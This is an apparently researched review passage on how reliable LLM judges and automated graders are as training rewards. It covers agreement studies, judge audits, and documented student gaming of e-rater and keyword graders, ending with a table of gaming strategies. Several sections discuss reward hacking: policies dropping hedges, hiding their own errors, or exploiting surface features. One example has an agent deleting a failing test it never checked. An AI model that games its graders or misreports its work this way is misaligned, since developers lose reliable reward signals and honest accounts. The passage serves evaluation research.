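The comparison also mixes architecture with training method. All 320 results from BERT-style models came after fine-tuning, which here means further training on human-marked answers to the same question. Only 80 of the 570 decoder results did, and the other 490 came from prompting alone. The regression has a term for training method, but it can't fully separate the two effects because BERT-style models nearly always occur with fine-tuning and decoders with prompting. One study supplied 360 of the prompted results, with a median QWK of 0.45. In another, which had mostly decoders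 and mostly fine-tuned results, the median was 0.72, about the same as in the BERT studies. When Hardy left out the study with 360 results and one other with doubtful data, the gap shrank to between 0.14 and 0.28, and the interval included zero in eight of nine versions of the regression. Hardy advises readers to trust the direction of the coefficients and not their size. Prompted general-purpose models clearly did worse than models tuned to the question, but it is unclear how much of that difference comes from architecture.

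Questions that human markers found easy were no easier for the models. The coefficient for human agreement was 0.00, but with only ten questions the interval runs from −0.27 to 0.28, so a moderate relationship could exist. The clearest case is question 7, on which human markers had a QWK of 0.968 with each other, while the best model reached 0.734 and GPT-4 reached 0.495. Students had to read a story, name one trait of a character called Rose, and support it with a detail. Some wrote that she was "frustrated" or "helping", which is a feeling or an action in one scene rather than a lasting trait. Human markers saw this easily, but the models often accepted such answers. In informal tests, adding the full story and more detailed instructions made little difference.

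These are systematic false positives, because any plausible word about Rose may earn the point.

### Whether newer models do better

The newest model in Hardy's data is GPT-4.1 mini, from 2025, and most of the others, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are older. Nobody seems to have published results for 2026 models on the same ten questions, so the best available evidence comes from other kinds of text.

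*Scheming in the wild* (2026) tested nine language models on using a rubric to score 52 online posts about possible scheming by AI systems. Claude Opus 4.6 had a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.77 with the consensus of two human reviewers, while the reviewers had a QWK of 0.70 with each other. The comparison favors the model a little, because a consensus is less noisy than one person's score and the researchers picked the best of the nine models on the same posts. The result is still encouraging, since 0.77 is far above the median of 0.45 for prompted models in the largest of the ASAP-SAS studies.

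Results are less favorable for university marking. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. They tried 27 prompts per model on a fifth of the assignments, kept the one with the smallest error, and tested it on the remaining 608. They also averaged the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

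| University | Best single model | Its QWK | QWK of the weighted average | Average error of the weighted average, in marks out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 5.2 |
| Nottingham | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 5.2 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 8.3 |

GPT-5.4 was the best model at Cambridge and the worst at Manchester Metropolitan. Differences in the mix of strong and weak assignments explain only about an eighth of the gap in average error between the two universities. The rest comes from larger errors on work that human markers had given similar grades. Corsi and colleagues can't say whether the cause is the assignments, the students' writing or the human marks.

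The effect of the prompt also depended on the model. Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks across the 27 prompts, while GPT-5.4's stayed between 8.8 and 9.5. Including the university's full rubric increased Gemini's error by 1.3 marks on average and made almost no difference to the other two models. The prompts that worked best at one university were often not the best at another, although some of these comparisons used as few as 27 assignments and may reflect chance. A developer who found a good judge prompt on one set of explanations would have little reason to expect it to be the best on another.

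### Combining several graders

As the table shows, averaging three models from three companies gained almost nothing over using the best one. This result tests Sunkavalli's finding that several judges are more reliable than one, which came from an analysis that could not separate the judges' shared mistakes from real differences in quality. Corsi and colleagues compared the models with human marks, so shared mistakes counted against the models. All three models erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. The models agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed with the human markers least.

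Some of this apparent error may come from the human markers. Each assignment had a single official mark, and if that mark was too low, three models that judged the work correctly would all seem too generous. But there is also evidence that the models share a tendency to reward certain features of writing. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features, including length, vocabulary and sentence complexity. These features and the university together explained 38.5% of the variance in the averaged machine marks and 11.1% of the variance in the human marks. More complex sentences were associated with higher machine marks but had no detectable link to human marks, though the human estimate is imprecise.

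*Scheming in the wild* tested pairs of models and also found none better than Opus 4.6 alone. According to Hardy, the best results on ASAP-SAS come from combinations, but each model in them was fine-tuned to a single question.

In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) use "ensemble" to mean choosing the best combination of model and prompt for each criterion, rather than averaging scores. They chose from 15 open-weight models, using 631 German answers to economics and medicine tasks that two to five trained markers had scored. For each criterion, they replaced one human marker with a model and checked whether agreement within the group fell. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as QWK does but allows for more than two markers.

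Baumartz and colleagues tried replacing a human marker 20,464 times, or about 200 times for each of 103 criteria. For 91 of the criteria, at least one combination could replace a marker without lowering agreement, but only 14.6% of all the replacements passed this test. They selected the successful combinations using the same answers they tested them on, so some probably passed by luck. They describe the 91 as a best case and recommend checking any model against human scores for each task and criterion.

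### Why the figures run from zero to 0.97

*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies from 2022 to August 2025, most of which used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Reported quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. Li and colleagues did not calculate an average because the studies reported their results too differently. They also dropped a plan to record which studies used fine-tuning or special prompts, because the papers often did not make this clear.

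One cause is disagreement among the human markers whose scores set the standard. In the German study, they reached an alpha of 0.97 on one medical treatment criterion but 0.04 on whether an answer about energy saving came to a clear conclusion. The second criterion looks like a simple yes-or-no matter, and it reached 0.54 on a different economics task. Only 5 of the 31 economics criteria reached even a tentatively acceptable level, compared with 32 of 72 in medicine. Models could more easily take a marker's place where the markers disagreed, partly because removing someone whose scores differ from everyone else's raises agreement whoever replaces them. A model's success in replacing a marker is therefore weak evidence that it applied the criterion correctly.

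A grader can agree with a human marker more closely than two markers agree with each other, so agreement between markers is not quite the ceiling it is often taken to be. In classical test theory, if two equally reliable markers correlate at *r*, each of them correlates with the true score at √*r*. Earlier studies of British university marking, cited by Corsi and colleagues, found correlations between markers from 0.47 to 0.93. At 0.47, a grader that always returned the true score would correlate with a single marker at √0.47, or 0.69. A grader that only matched the human figure of 0.47 would be about as noisy as one marker and would have plenty of room to improve. Low agreement between markers also makes it hard to tell the machine's errors from theirs, which is why Question 7, where the humans agreed on nearly everything, is informative.

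When answers vary little in quality, agreement can fall toward zero even if neither the human nor the machine marks badly. Suppose each makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 marks. If the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 5 marks, the two sets of scores will correlate at 25/(25 + 2.25), or 0.92. If that standard deviation is only 1 mark, the correlation will be 1/(1 + 2.25), or 0.31.

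Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, had five models score 67 long Italian essays from a master's course in psychology. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) with the human scores ran from −0.04 to 0.02, the worst result in the literature. This is probably due in large part to the narrow range of the human totals, half of which fell between 25 and 28 on a 30-point scale. DeepSeek's totals differed from the human ones by only 1.7 points on average but had almost no correlation with them. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 gave every essay full marks for relevance. The models couldn't rank these good essays as the course's markers did, but the study doesn't show whether another human could have. Gaggioli and colleagues could not calculate agreement between the human markers because nobody had recorded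 who marked which essay.

A wide scale can have the opposite effect. Seuti and Ray Choudhury report a QWK of 0.96 for GPT-4o mini on a data set that combines eight groups of essays, scored on scales ranging from 0–3 to 0–60. If they pooled the groups before calculating QWK, much of that agreement could come from the model using the right scale for each group.

Agreement was also slightly lower on short answers than on essays. Average QWK for the three models was about 0.42 to 0.43 on essays and 0.34 to 0.43 on short answers. A short answer gives a grader less evidence, and a single missing word can decide the mark, but length can't be the main factor because the Italian essays ran to 2,500 words or more.

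Finally, the grading tasks differed between studies. Of the 65 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, 55 used essays from language learning and only seven used essays about a subject such as physics. Language scores depend on grammar and organization, and a language model can presumably detect how students differ in these. Judging whether a particular claim is present and correct is harder, and closer to what a grader of explanations has to do.

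### From student answers to model explanations

Some of the difficulty in this research is specific to students. Hardy suggests that children's phonetic spelling causes errors because the models split unfamiliar spellings into tokens that were rare in training. A policy spells correctly, so this problem should not arise.

Fluent prose can also mislead a grader. In student work, writing quality carries some information about content quality, and length and information density were the strongest predictors of human marks in the British assignments, so a grader that relies on such features will often be right. But a policy can write a long, well-organized explanation whether or not the explanation is correct, so the same features would be very weak evidence of correctness. Corsi and colleagues raise this concern about students who use AI to write, since a grader that responds to style will have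 most trouble with uniformly polished work. No study here had one grader score both student and machine prose on the same questions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The highest figures also depend on fine-tuning the grader on many marked answers to the same question. ASAP-SAS has more than 1,000 human-marked answers per question, but in a training set of explanations, nearly every prompt is new and has none. Seuti and Ray Choudhury instead put five marked examples from one data set into the prompt and had the model grade another. Using short science answers as examples for short English writing tasks lowered QWK by 9% to 17%, depending on the model. Essay examples lowered it by 13% to 76% on the same tasks. When they used examples from one essay set to grade another, QWK rose by 9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell by 96% for Llama 4 Scout. Figures for prompted graders are therefore a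 better guide than figures for fine-tuned ones to how reliably explanations can be graded, but giving prompted graders examples from other tasks can make them less accurate.

QWK is too harsh for this purpose in one respect. The models that marked the British assignments compressed their scores, turning a 10-mark gap between two assignments into a gap of about 3. Claude also marked too low, and adding 3.9 marks to each of its scores raised its QWK from 0.39 to 0.46 without changing the order of the assignments. Both faults would matter to students, but GRPO removes them when it standardizes the rewards within each group.

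Developers need to know how well a judge ranks several replies to the same prompt when the replies are about equally good, but most agreement studies don't report this. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) comes closer. It examines agreement at different levels of answer quality, with graders that include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and reports that agreement is worse for answers of middling quality. These answers are partly right, as many of a policy's explanations will be during training.

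## Audits of judges: repeated scoring and edited answers

An agreement study produces one overall figure, which shows little about why a judge goes wrong. Two other designs can separate the causes. In one, many judges score the same texts several times. In the other, researchers edit a text in a known way and check whether the verdict changes when it should.

### Many judges, the same essays

The variance figures that Sunkavalli calculated for Brazilian practice essays come from a larger audit, dated August 2026. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the scores. The twelve judges were six Claude models, three Amazon models, two Meta models and one Qwen model. Eleven of the judges scored 1,400 English essays from a Hewlett Foundation collection in addition to the 977 Brazilian essays. Two trained markers had scored every English essay, so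 the differences between their scores give a human baseline.

The judges differed widely in severity, meaning how high or low they score on average. On the Brazilian essays' 1,000-point scale, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. Every judge's scores correlated with the human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who chose a judge by correlation would not see the 219-point gap. On the English essays, the two trained markers' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges will spread more widely than two people, but even by standard deviation, which allows for this, the judges varied 8 to 15 times as much as the markers.

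GRPO removes a judge's severity when it affects every reply in a group equally, but severity was a fairly small part of the error. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's average error from 100 human-marked essays and subtracted it from the judge's other scores, but the typical error fell only from 191 points to 160. Some of the remaining error is noise in the human marks. The rest is disagreement about which essays are better, and GRPO would pass that disagreement on to a policy.

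Halo is the tendency for one overall impression to affect every part of a score. With strong halo, a judge that rates an explanation's style highly also gives it a higher score for honesty, and a rubric of ten criteria works much like a single overall rating. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation left between sub-scores after a statistical model had accounted for essay quality and judge severity. The pre-registered comparison gave 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for trained markers, but the judges had scored Brazilian essays and the markers English ones. Sunkavalli then had the judges score two of the English essay sets on the same traits as the markers. The judges' medians were 0.19 and 0.37, and the markers' values ran from 0.36 to 0.59. So there is no good evidence that judges show more halo than trained people. In a separate test with six cheaper judges, asking for each sub-score in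 its own call cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16.

Inconsistency between runs was the easiest fault to fix. Between 38% and 100% of it came from the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Setting the temperature to zero made one judge perfectly repeatable, but it changed each judge's average severity by at most 9 points.

Changing the version of a judge had a much larger effect.

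| Change of judge | Shift in average score | Correlation with human marks | QWK with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

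Sunkavalli had predicted that these shifts would leave QWK unchanged, but QWK changed detectably in four of the five cases. The correlations barely changed, so most of the change in QWK probably reflects severity. A GRPO run that switched judges partway might therefore be affected less than the first column suggests. Its average reward would still be misleading, since a switch from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite would raise it by an eighth of the scale even if the policy had not improved. Developers can guard against this by having both versions score a fixed set of texts. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. This check requires access to the old version, which developers can lose. The provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 from Sunkavalli's account during the study, so it never scored the English essays.

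### Changing the surface or the substance

A judge can be consistent and reasonably lenient while responding to the wrong things. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by editing scientific claims and comparing seven judges' verdicts before and after each edit. The judges assessed whether each claim went further than its evidence. A good judge should respond to the edits that made a claim broader or more certain and ignore those that changed only the order of its clauses, its formality or its formatting.

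Let *J*(*x*) be the verdict on a text *x*, and let *Tx* be the same text after an edit *T*. Invariance is the probability that the verdict stays the same after a surface edit, and sensitivity is the probability that it changes after an edit of substance:

$$S = \Pr\big[J(x)=J(Tx)\big]_{\,T\ \text{surface}} \qquad R = \Pr\big[J(x)\neq J(Tx)\big]_{\,T\ \text{substance}}$$

Neither invariance nor sensitivity can replace the other. A judge that passes every text has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, while a judge that reverses its verdict after any edit has an invariance of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Both judges are useless, but averaging the two measures would give each a score of 0.5.

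The table shows how such edits might look on an explanation. Suppose an agent has deleted a test. The agent's log shows that the test failed on two refunds out of forty and that the agent never checked the test's expected values. The criterion is that the explanation claims no more than the log supports. The last column shows how often the study's seven judges changed their verdict after edits of the same type.

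| Version | Text | Should the verdict change? | Judges' rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The test failed on two refunds, perhaps because its expected values were out of date, so I deleted it. | | |
| Clauses reordered | I deleted the test because it failed on two refunds, perhaps because its expected values were out of date. | No | 8.4% |
| Quantity inflated | The test failed on every refund, perhaps because its expected values were out of date, so I deleted it. | Yes | 44.5% |
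| Hedge removed | The test failed on two refunds because its expected values were out of date, so I deleted it. | Yes | 21.0% |

Chen and colleagues had three people, rather than a model, judge whether each edit changed the claim's meaning. The three compared the two versions of each claim without knowing which was the original, and the researchers kept only edits that a majority judged to have the intended effect. The researchers dropped two types of surface edit, padding and added detail, because the three people disagreed too often about whether these changed the claim. The invariance figure therefore doesn't cover added length, probably the surface feature developers worry about most.

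A strict cut-off makes a judge look insensitive, and a loose one makes it look unstable. The researchers therefore asked for graded scores and chose each judge's cut-off themselves, requiring an invariance of at least 0.90. At those cut-offs, the judges ignored about 19 in 20 of the edits they should have ignored (average invariance 0.945), but caught only about a third of the edits they should have caught (average sensitivity 0.319). Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout the least at 0.093.

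The repeatability of a judge's grades did not indicate how sensitive the judge was. When the judges graded the same texts again, agreement with their first grades was 0.97 for Llama 4 Scout and 0.41 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of the difference may be because Haiku gave more finely spaced grades, which are harder to repeat exactly.

All seven judges responded more to edits that broadened a claim (average 0.383) than to edits that made it more certain (average 0.262). This is worrying for explanations, because a model often has to guess why something happened, and changing "perhaps because" to "because" falsely reports that guess as fact. In Messick's terms, low sensitivity to lost hedges is construct underrepresentation, and a policy may drop the hedge if another criterion, such as clarity, rewards a plainer sentence.

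The seven judges were all small or inexpensive models, and larger ones may do better. But developers often use cheap judges in training because a run needs so many verdicts.

### Labels that reward the surface

Chen and colleagues also suggest a reason why earlier tests of judges missed this problem. Surface features partly predict the labels in common test sets, so a judge can agree with some of those labels without assessing quality. They examined five public data sets. In four, each item is a pair of answers with one marked as better, and a simple predictor using features such as length, punctuation and formatting picked the better answer 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The fifth, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single answers, which surface features predicted only slightly better than chance.

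Human votes in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, had the highest figure, 67.4%. RewardBench's control to stop longer answers from winning reversed the pattern, so picking the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench did best, at 54.7%, because it includes every answer in several styles and compares across them.

Agreement of 70% on MT-Bench is weak evidence that a judge responds to the meaning of the answers, since a program that ignores meaning matches the labels nearly as often. These figures don't prove that judges rely on such features, and a judge that matches 90% of the labels must be using something else too.

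### Judges against physicians

Model-written medical answers have the best human baseline, because HealthBench includes a large set of physicians' verdicts on individual criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, made by 186 physicians applying 34 criteria to model replies. HealthBench's own judge, GPT-4.1, had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. Macro-F1 counts both wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections, gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, and equals 1 for a perfect judge. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026) repeated the test on 3,000 examples and found 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 for physicians against one another.

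So the judge did about as well as a physician, which is a modest standard because physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases about whether a reply met a criterion. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, so differences in strictness were not the main cause. The choice of criterion explained at most 6.9% of the variance in disagreement, so a few bad criteria were not the main cause either. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians mostly agreed about clearly good replies and split on borderline ones. Part of this pattern follows from their definition of a borderline reply, which used the same verdicts, but a weaker pattern remained when they left out the verdict they were trying to predict. Graders also agree less about students' short answers when the answers are of middling quality.

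Missing information in the question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. The effect explains only about 3% of the variance, but it suggests that giving a judge the agent's log would do more than help it catch false claims.

Newer judges score higher than individual physicians. *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench from November 2026, has 997 verdicts on which physicians settled their disagreements. Nine judge configurations scored between 0.795 and 0.851 on a similar F1 measure, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.850 and the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B at 0.851. Individual physicians scored 0.756 against each other. Using settled verdicts raises the judges' scores somewhat, as using a consensus usually does.

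Even the best of these judges, Qwen3.8-27B, did not always give the same verdict twice. When it regraded the same replies on identically worded criteria, 7.3% of its verdicts flipped. At that rate, about 12 of 160 verdicts would flip across sixteen replies and ten criteria. When a machine reworded the criteria without deliberately changing their substance, the rate rose to 10.7%.

### A judge trained on expert ratings

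Judging whether an argument is good is harder than checking for the facts listed in a medical rubric, and judges make some glaring mistakes at it. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a post from August 2026, describes fine-tuning Qwen 3.6-27B to rate critiques of arguments in areas such as philosophy and AI safety. The ratings came from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), which has 951 critiques with expert scores for strength, correctness, clarity and other qualities. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which used the human-written critiques, reports that each was scored by a single reference rater, so the judge may have learned one person's standards.

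The untrained model often overrated fluent but bad critiques. One test set had 58 model-written critiques that the expert had scored 0.1 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. The untrained model scored 29% of them 0.9 or more, compared with 10% of equally bad critiques written by people. After fine-tuning, both figures fell to zero. The 29% may be somewhat inflated, because other judges had screened the model-written critiques for the data set, and this screening favored critiques that judges overrate. Fine-tuning also closed about half the gap between the untrained model and Claude Opus 4.8 in ranking critiques.

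The fine-tuned judge might only have learned to penalize the style of model-written text. To check, the researchers tested it on reworded critiques and on Mandarin translations. The improvement remained after rewording, but in Mandarin the fine-tuned judge did worse than the original judge on two of the five data splits. Stopping the training early may partly explain this, since training four times as long on one of the other splits cut the error in Mandarin from 0.084 to 0.055.

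This is good evidence that the ratings don't depend on memorized phrasing. However, the test only checks whether ratings stay the same when a critique is reworded, and a reworded critique keeps many superficial features, such as its length and confident tone. Nobody made small changes to the substance, such as reversing one step of an argument, to see whether the rating fell. The researchers have not yet trained a policy against the judge, and they expect reward hacking to be a major challenge when someone does.

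### Explanations that have to mention something unpleasant

A moderation system that removes a post may need to explain what was hateful about it, and a good explanation often has to spell out the stereotype. Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026), in *HARM*, had four language models explain 30,899 social media posts at three levels of information. At the first level, the models received only the post. At the second, they also received a label for whether people had found the post offensive, and at the third they received the targeted group and the implied stereotype.

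General-purpose reward models, which learn from human preferences to score text, tended to score the vaguer explanations higher. One scored the third-level explanation above the second-level one in 28% of pairs, and another did so in 23%. The average for four language-model judges was 11%, though ties may have lowered that figure, since equal ratings don't count as a preference for either explanation. Rewards were higher for inoffensive wording, and cleaned-up versions of explanations received 37% more reward on average.

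The human evidence is weaker than the word "accurate" suggests. Crowd workers ranked explanations of 200 posts by how well they captured the post, and for offensive posts they preferred the third level to the second 59% of the time. The reward models were therefore not always wrong to choose the vaguer text. But they strongly favored it, while people tended to prefer the more specific text, and they did so because of something a policy can easily control. Training against either reward model would presumably teach a policy to leave out the stereotype.

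Vecchi and colleagues' reward model preferred the third level in 79% of pairs, well above the human rate, because they trained it to expect that order. Their study concerns whether an explanation is right about the post, not whether it names what led the model to flag the post.

### A good judge with the wrong question

A June 2026 preprint reported that AI agents working in a team spread errors to one another, which it called contamination. Three agents planned a trip, and the experimenter gave the booking agent the wrong destination. When every agent could read the others' messages, a judge's measure of hallucination rose from 0.492 to 0.658.

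*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) withdraws the claim. A judge of this kind flags any statement that conflicts with the facts, so it can flag an agent for correctly reporting a teammate's mistake, as in "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona", where Lisbon is the wrong city. The original outputs no longer existed, so Rodrigues re-scored a later version of the experiment, in which the measured rate had risen by 0.265. Three new judges labelled whether each output asserted a wrong value as its own or attributed it to someone else.

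Sharing messages raised the rate of wrong values by 0.200 when Rodrigues counted every mention, but changed it by −0.021 (95% interval −0.046 to 0.004) when only assertions counted. Of 50 outputs from teammates who had seen the wrong destination, 49 attributed it to another source and one gave the right city.

The new judges nearly reproduced the original result when given the original question, so better judges would not have prevented the mistake. No human has checked their labels yet. Later experiments were less clear. In one set of new trials, assertions fell by 0.051 when two Claude judges both had to agree, and rose by 0.016 when either was enough.

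*JHealthBench-L* contains a simpler example. A translated rubric for a patient with chest pain required the reply to give Brazilian emergency numbers, although the patient was asking in Japanese. None of 54 replies met that criterion, but 48 did after physicians changed the number to Japan's 119.

This kind of failure is especially dangerous for explanations of a model's own conduct, because an honest explanation often has to repeat an error. Suppose an agent writes, "I told you the backup had finished, but it hadn't." A judge following a criterion such as "contains no false statement about the backup" could penalize that reply and reward one that never mentions the earlier claim. Training would then push the policy toward hiding its mistakes.

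### From fixed texts to a changing policy

If an audit shows that a judge misses most deleted hedges, a developer knows not to rely on that judge for calibrated language. A clean result is weaker evidence, because it covers only the edits that the auditors thought to make.

Averages that look good in an audit may also be too low for training. Suppose a policy writes sixteen replies that differ only in wording, and the judge has an invariance of 0.945. If each of the other fifteen replies has an independent 5.5% chance of getting a different verdict from the first, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.945¹⁵, or 57%. GRPO would turn that stray verdict into an update as large as one from a real difference in quality.

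These updates add up if the judge keeps favoring the same wording, and average invariance doesn't show whether it does. An audit also doesn't show how often the policy already writes wording that triggers a known weakness, or whether that wording loses more points on other criteria than it gains from the weakness.

The audited texts also came from writers who had never received a score from the judge. Developers can repeat an audit on replies from several stages of training to see whether the judge's errors are becoming more common, but by then training has already changed the policy.

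## Observed and simulated cheating: how students game automated graders

Some students have used the scores they get back from automated graders to work out what the graders reward. Researchers call it gaming when a student writes to gain credit without the knowledge or skill the test is meant to measure. Direct evidence of gaming on real exams is scarce. Most of what we know comes from people whom researchers invited to cheat, or from simulations in which a program writes the bad answers.

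### Invited attempts to fool an essay grader

E-rater is a program from Educational Testing Service (ETS) that scores essays, including those in the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for applicants to graduate school. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited specialists in writing, linguistics, language testing and software to write essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved. The specialists succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts to get too high a score, but in only 10 of 24 attempts to get too low a score, according to *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014).

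The National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE), which opposes machine scoring, gives further details of the experiment in *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*. Human readers scored these essays within a point of each other 92% of the time, while e-rater came within a point of the readers 65% of the time. E-rater gave a 6, the top mark, to some essays that people marked very low. Some of these essays repeated whole paragraphs. Others borrowed key phrases from the question and simply agreed with it, although the task was to analyse it.

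Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, tested whether an essay had to mean anything to score well. In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates built a program that turns up to three keywords into about 500 words of grammatical nonsense. E-rater gave a 6 to one of its essays, which contains the sentence "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life". Perelman submitted 38 essays to ETS's practice website for the GRE. None scored below 4, and 16 got a 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, a length Perelman reached by interleaving the paragraphs of two shorter essays.

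ETS responded with a detector, described in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, which Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) trained to distinguish BABEL essays from honest ones. It did so without error. It flagged only 76 of 434,656 essays from real tests, and human raters had already given all 76 the lowest score or judged them impossible to score. Cahill and colleagues add that students are unlikely to write anything so incoherent in an exam.

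Perelman agrees, so he says the detector solves a problem that doesn't exist. He thinks the real risk is that students learn to inflate their essays and memorise long, rare words, which the detector would almost certainly miss. The detector also left e-rater's underlying weakness in place. By Perelman's reading of ETS's results, a newer version of e-rater still gave nearly all BABEL essays a 5 out of 6 on one English-proficiency task.

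There is good evidence that e-rater overrated nonsense, but much less about how many test takers have benefited. The most suggestive case is that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human raters did, with no such gap for Taiwan or other Asian countries. One possible explanation, suggested by ETS researchers whom Perelman quotes, is that coaching schools were having students memorise long passages. A human rater may notice that such a passage is slightly off topic, while e-rater rewards its grammar and structure. Wendler and Bridgeman also report research suggesting that e-rater is lenient on grammatical errors and tends to overvalue long essays.

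### Keyword lists in homework

The best-known case of gaming in ordinary schoolwork comes from Edgenuity, a company that sells online courses. More than 20,000 US schools were using its platform in 2020, according to Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*. One boy got 50 out of 100 on his first short-answer homework. His mother looked at the correct answers the system showed afterwards and guessed that it was scanning for keywords. He then began writing two full sentences followed by a list of every word that might be relevant. For a question about the advantages of Constantinople's location, his list included wealth, caravan, ship, India and China, according to Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams*. The Independent quotes his mother as saying that he had gone from an F to an A+ "without learning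 a thing" and now got 100% on every assignment.

According to Techdirt, Edgenuity's website said that on some questions an answer with no keywords got 0% and an answer with at least one got 100%. On others, the percentage depended on how many keywords the answer contained. The accounts of students exploiting keyword scoring are anecdotes from families and students. One student said that submitting keywords when "completely clueless" worked more often than not. Privacy International reports that some students got a perfect score by copying the question into the answer box. None of these reports shows how common the practice was, and short answers were only a small part of the coursework.

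Edgenuity replied that its scores were not meant to "supplant" a teacher's grading, according to the education blog Curmudgucation (2020). The blog also responds to a more general defence, that such stories prove little because the writer wasn't trying to answer the question. It argues that students soon stop writing good-faith answers for a program that can't read them in good faith. The defence may be reasonable for a test in which nearly everyone is trying to answer, but it fails if students learn from their scores to stop trying, as this boy apparently did.

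### A class sets out to beat a grader

In *Fooling it*, Filighera, Steuer and Rensing had students in an educational technology course at the Technical University of Darmstadt try to game an automated grader. The grader was a BERT model that reproduced a design reported to outperform human graders. For a week, students could submit any answer they liked and see whether it was labelled correct, incorrect or contradictory (the opposite of the right answer). They knew that the grader used BERT, but otherwise had only these labels to guide them, much as a policy has only its rewards. They could earn bonus points in the final exam by reporting what they found.

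The class submitted 620 answers. The researchers excluded one, an attempt to run code on their server. The grader passed 44 (13.4%) of the 328 answers that the students themselves considered incorrect, and 10 of the 29 that they considered contradictory. Filighera and colleagues treat the 13.4% as a lower bound on how often the students could fool the grader, because students usually stopped submitting wrong answers once they found a trick that worked. Fourteen students commented on the grader, and only one found it sufficiently sound.

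One question asked why the root grows first when a seed germinates. The reference answer was that the root can then take up water for the plant. The grader accepted "plant water", "Because Chewbacca eats plant water" and "The plant needs no water". It rejected "Because the seed needs liquid."

That last rejection was typical, since the grader rejected half of the 262 correct answers. Eight of the fourteen students complained about this, and six complained that keywords were enough to pass. The grader was too strict on average but still easy to game. Making it stricter might not have helped, because the answers that wrongly passed had the features it checked for, and many of the good answers did not.

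### The shortcut behind each strategy

A grader can't measure understanding directly, so it measures things that usually accompany it. The table gives example answers to the question about roots for each of the main gaming strategies. An asterisk marks an answer that a grader accepted in one of these studies, and the other answers are invented.

| Strategy | Example | Shortcut it exploits |
|---|---|---|
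| List keywords | Root, soil, water, drink, nutrients, growth. | The grader looks for expected words and ignores how they fit together. |
| Stay close to the right wording, whatever it means | The plant needs no water.* | A small word such as "no" changes the meaning but hardly changes the similarity to a correct answer. |
| Reuse the question | When a seed germinates, the root grows first. | Correct answers share words with the question, or the grader works out the answer itself. |
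| Give several answers | To hold the plant up, to find food or to take up water. | The grader finds the right part and ignores the wrong ones. |
| Pad with adjectives and adverbs | The root grew because it immediately needs to help the plant stand up.* | The added word, or one like it, was more common in correct answers when the grader was learning. |
| Write at length, to a formula | There are many important reasons why the root grows first. Firstly, … | Better writers usually write more and connect their points more clearly. |

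All of these shortcuts work fairly well on honest answers. Whether a student mentions water, for example, is probably a good sign of whether they know why the root grows first. Perelman compares the problem to judging how well read people are by the books on their shelves, which is often a good guide but can fail because people can buy books without reading them.

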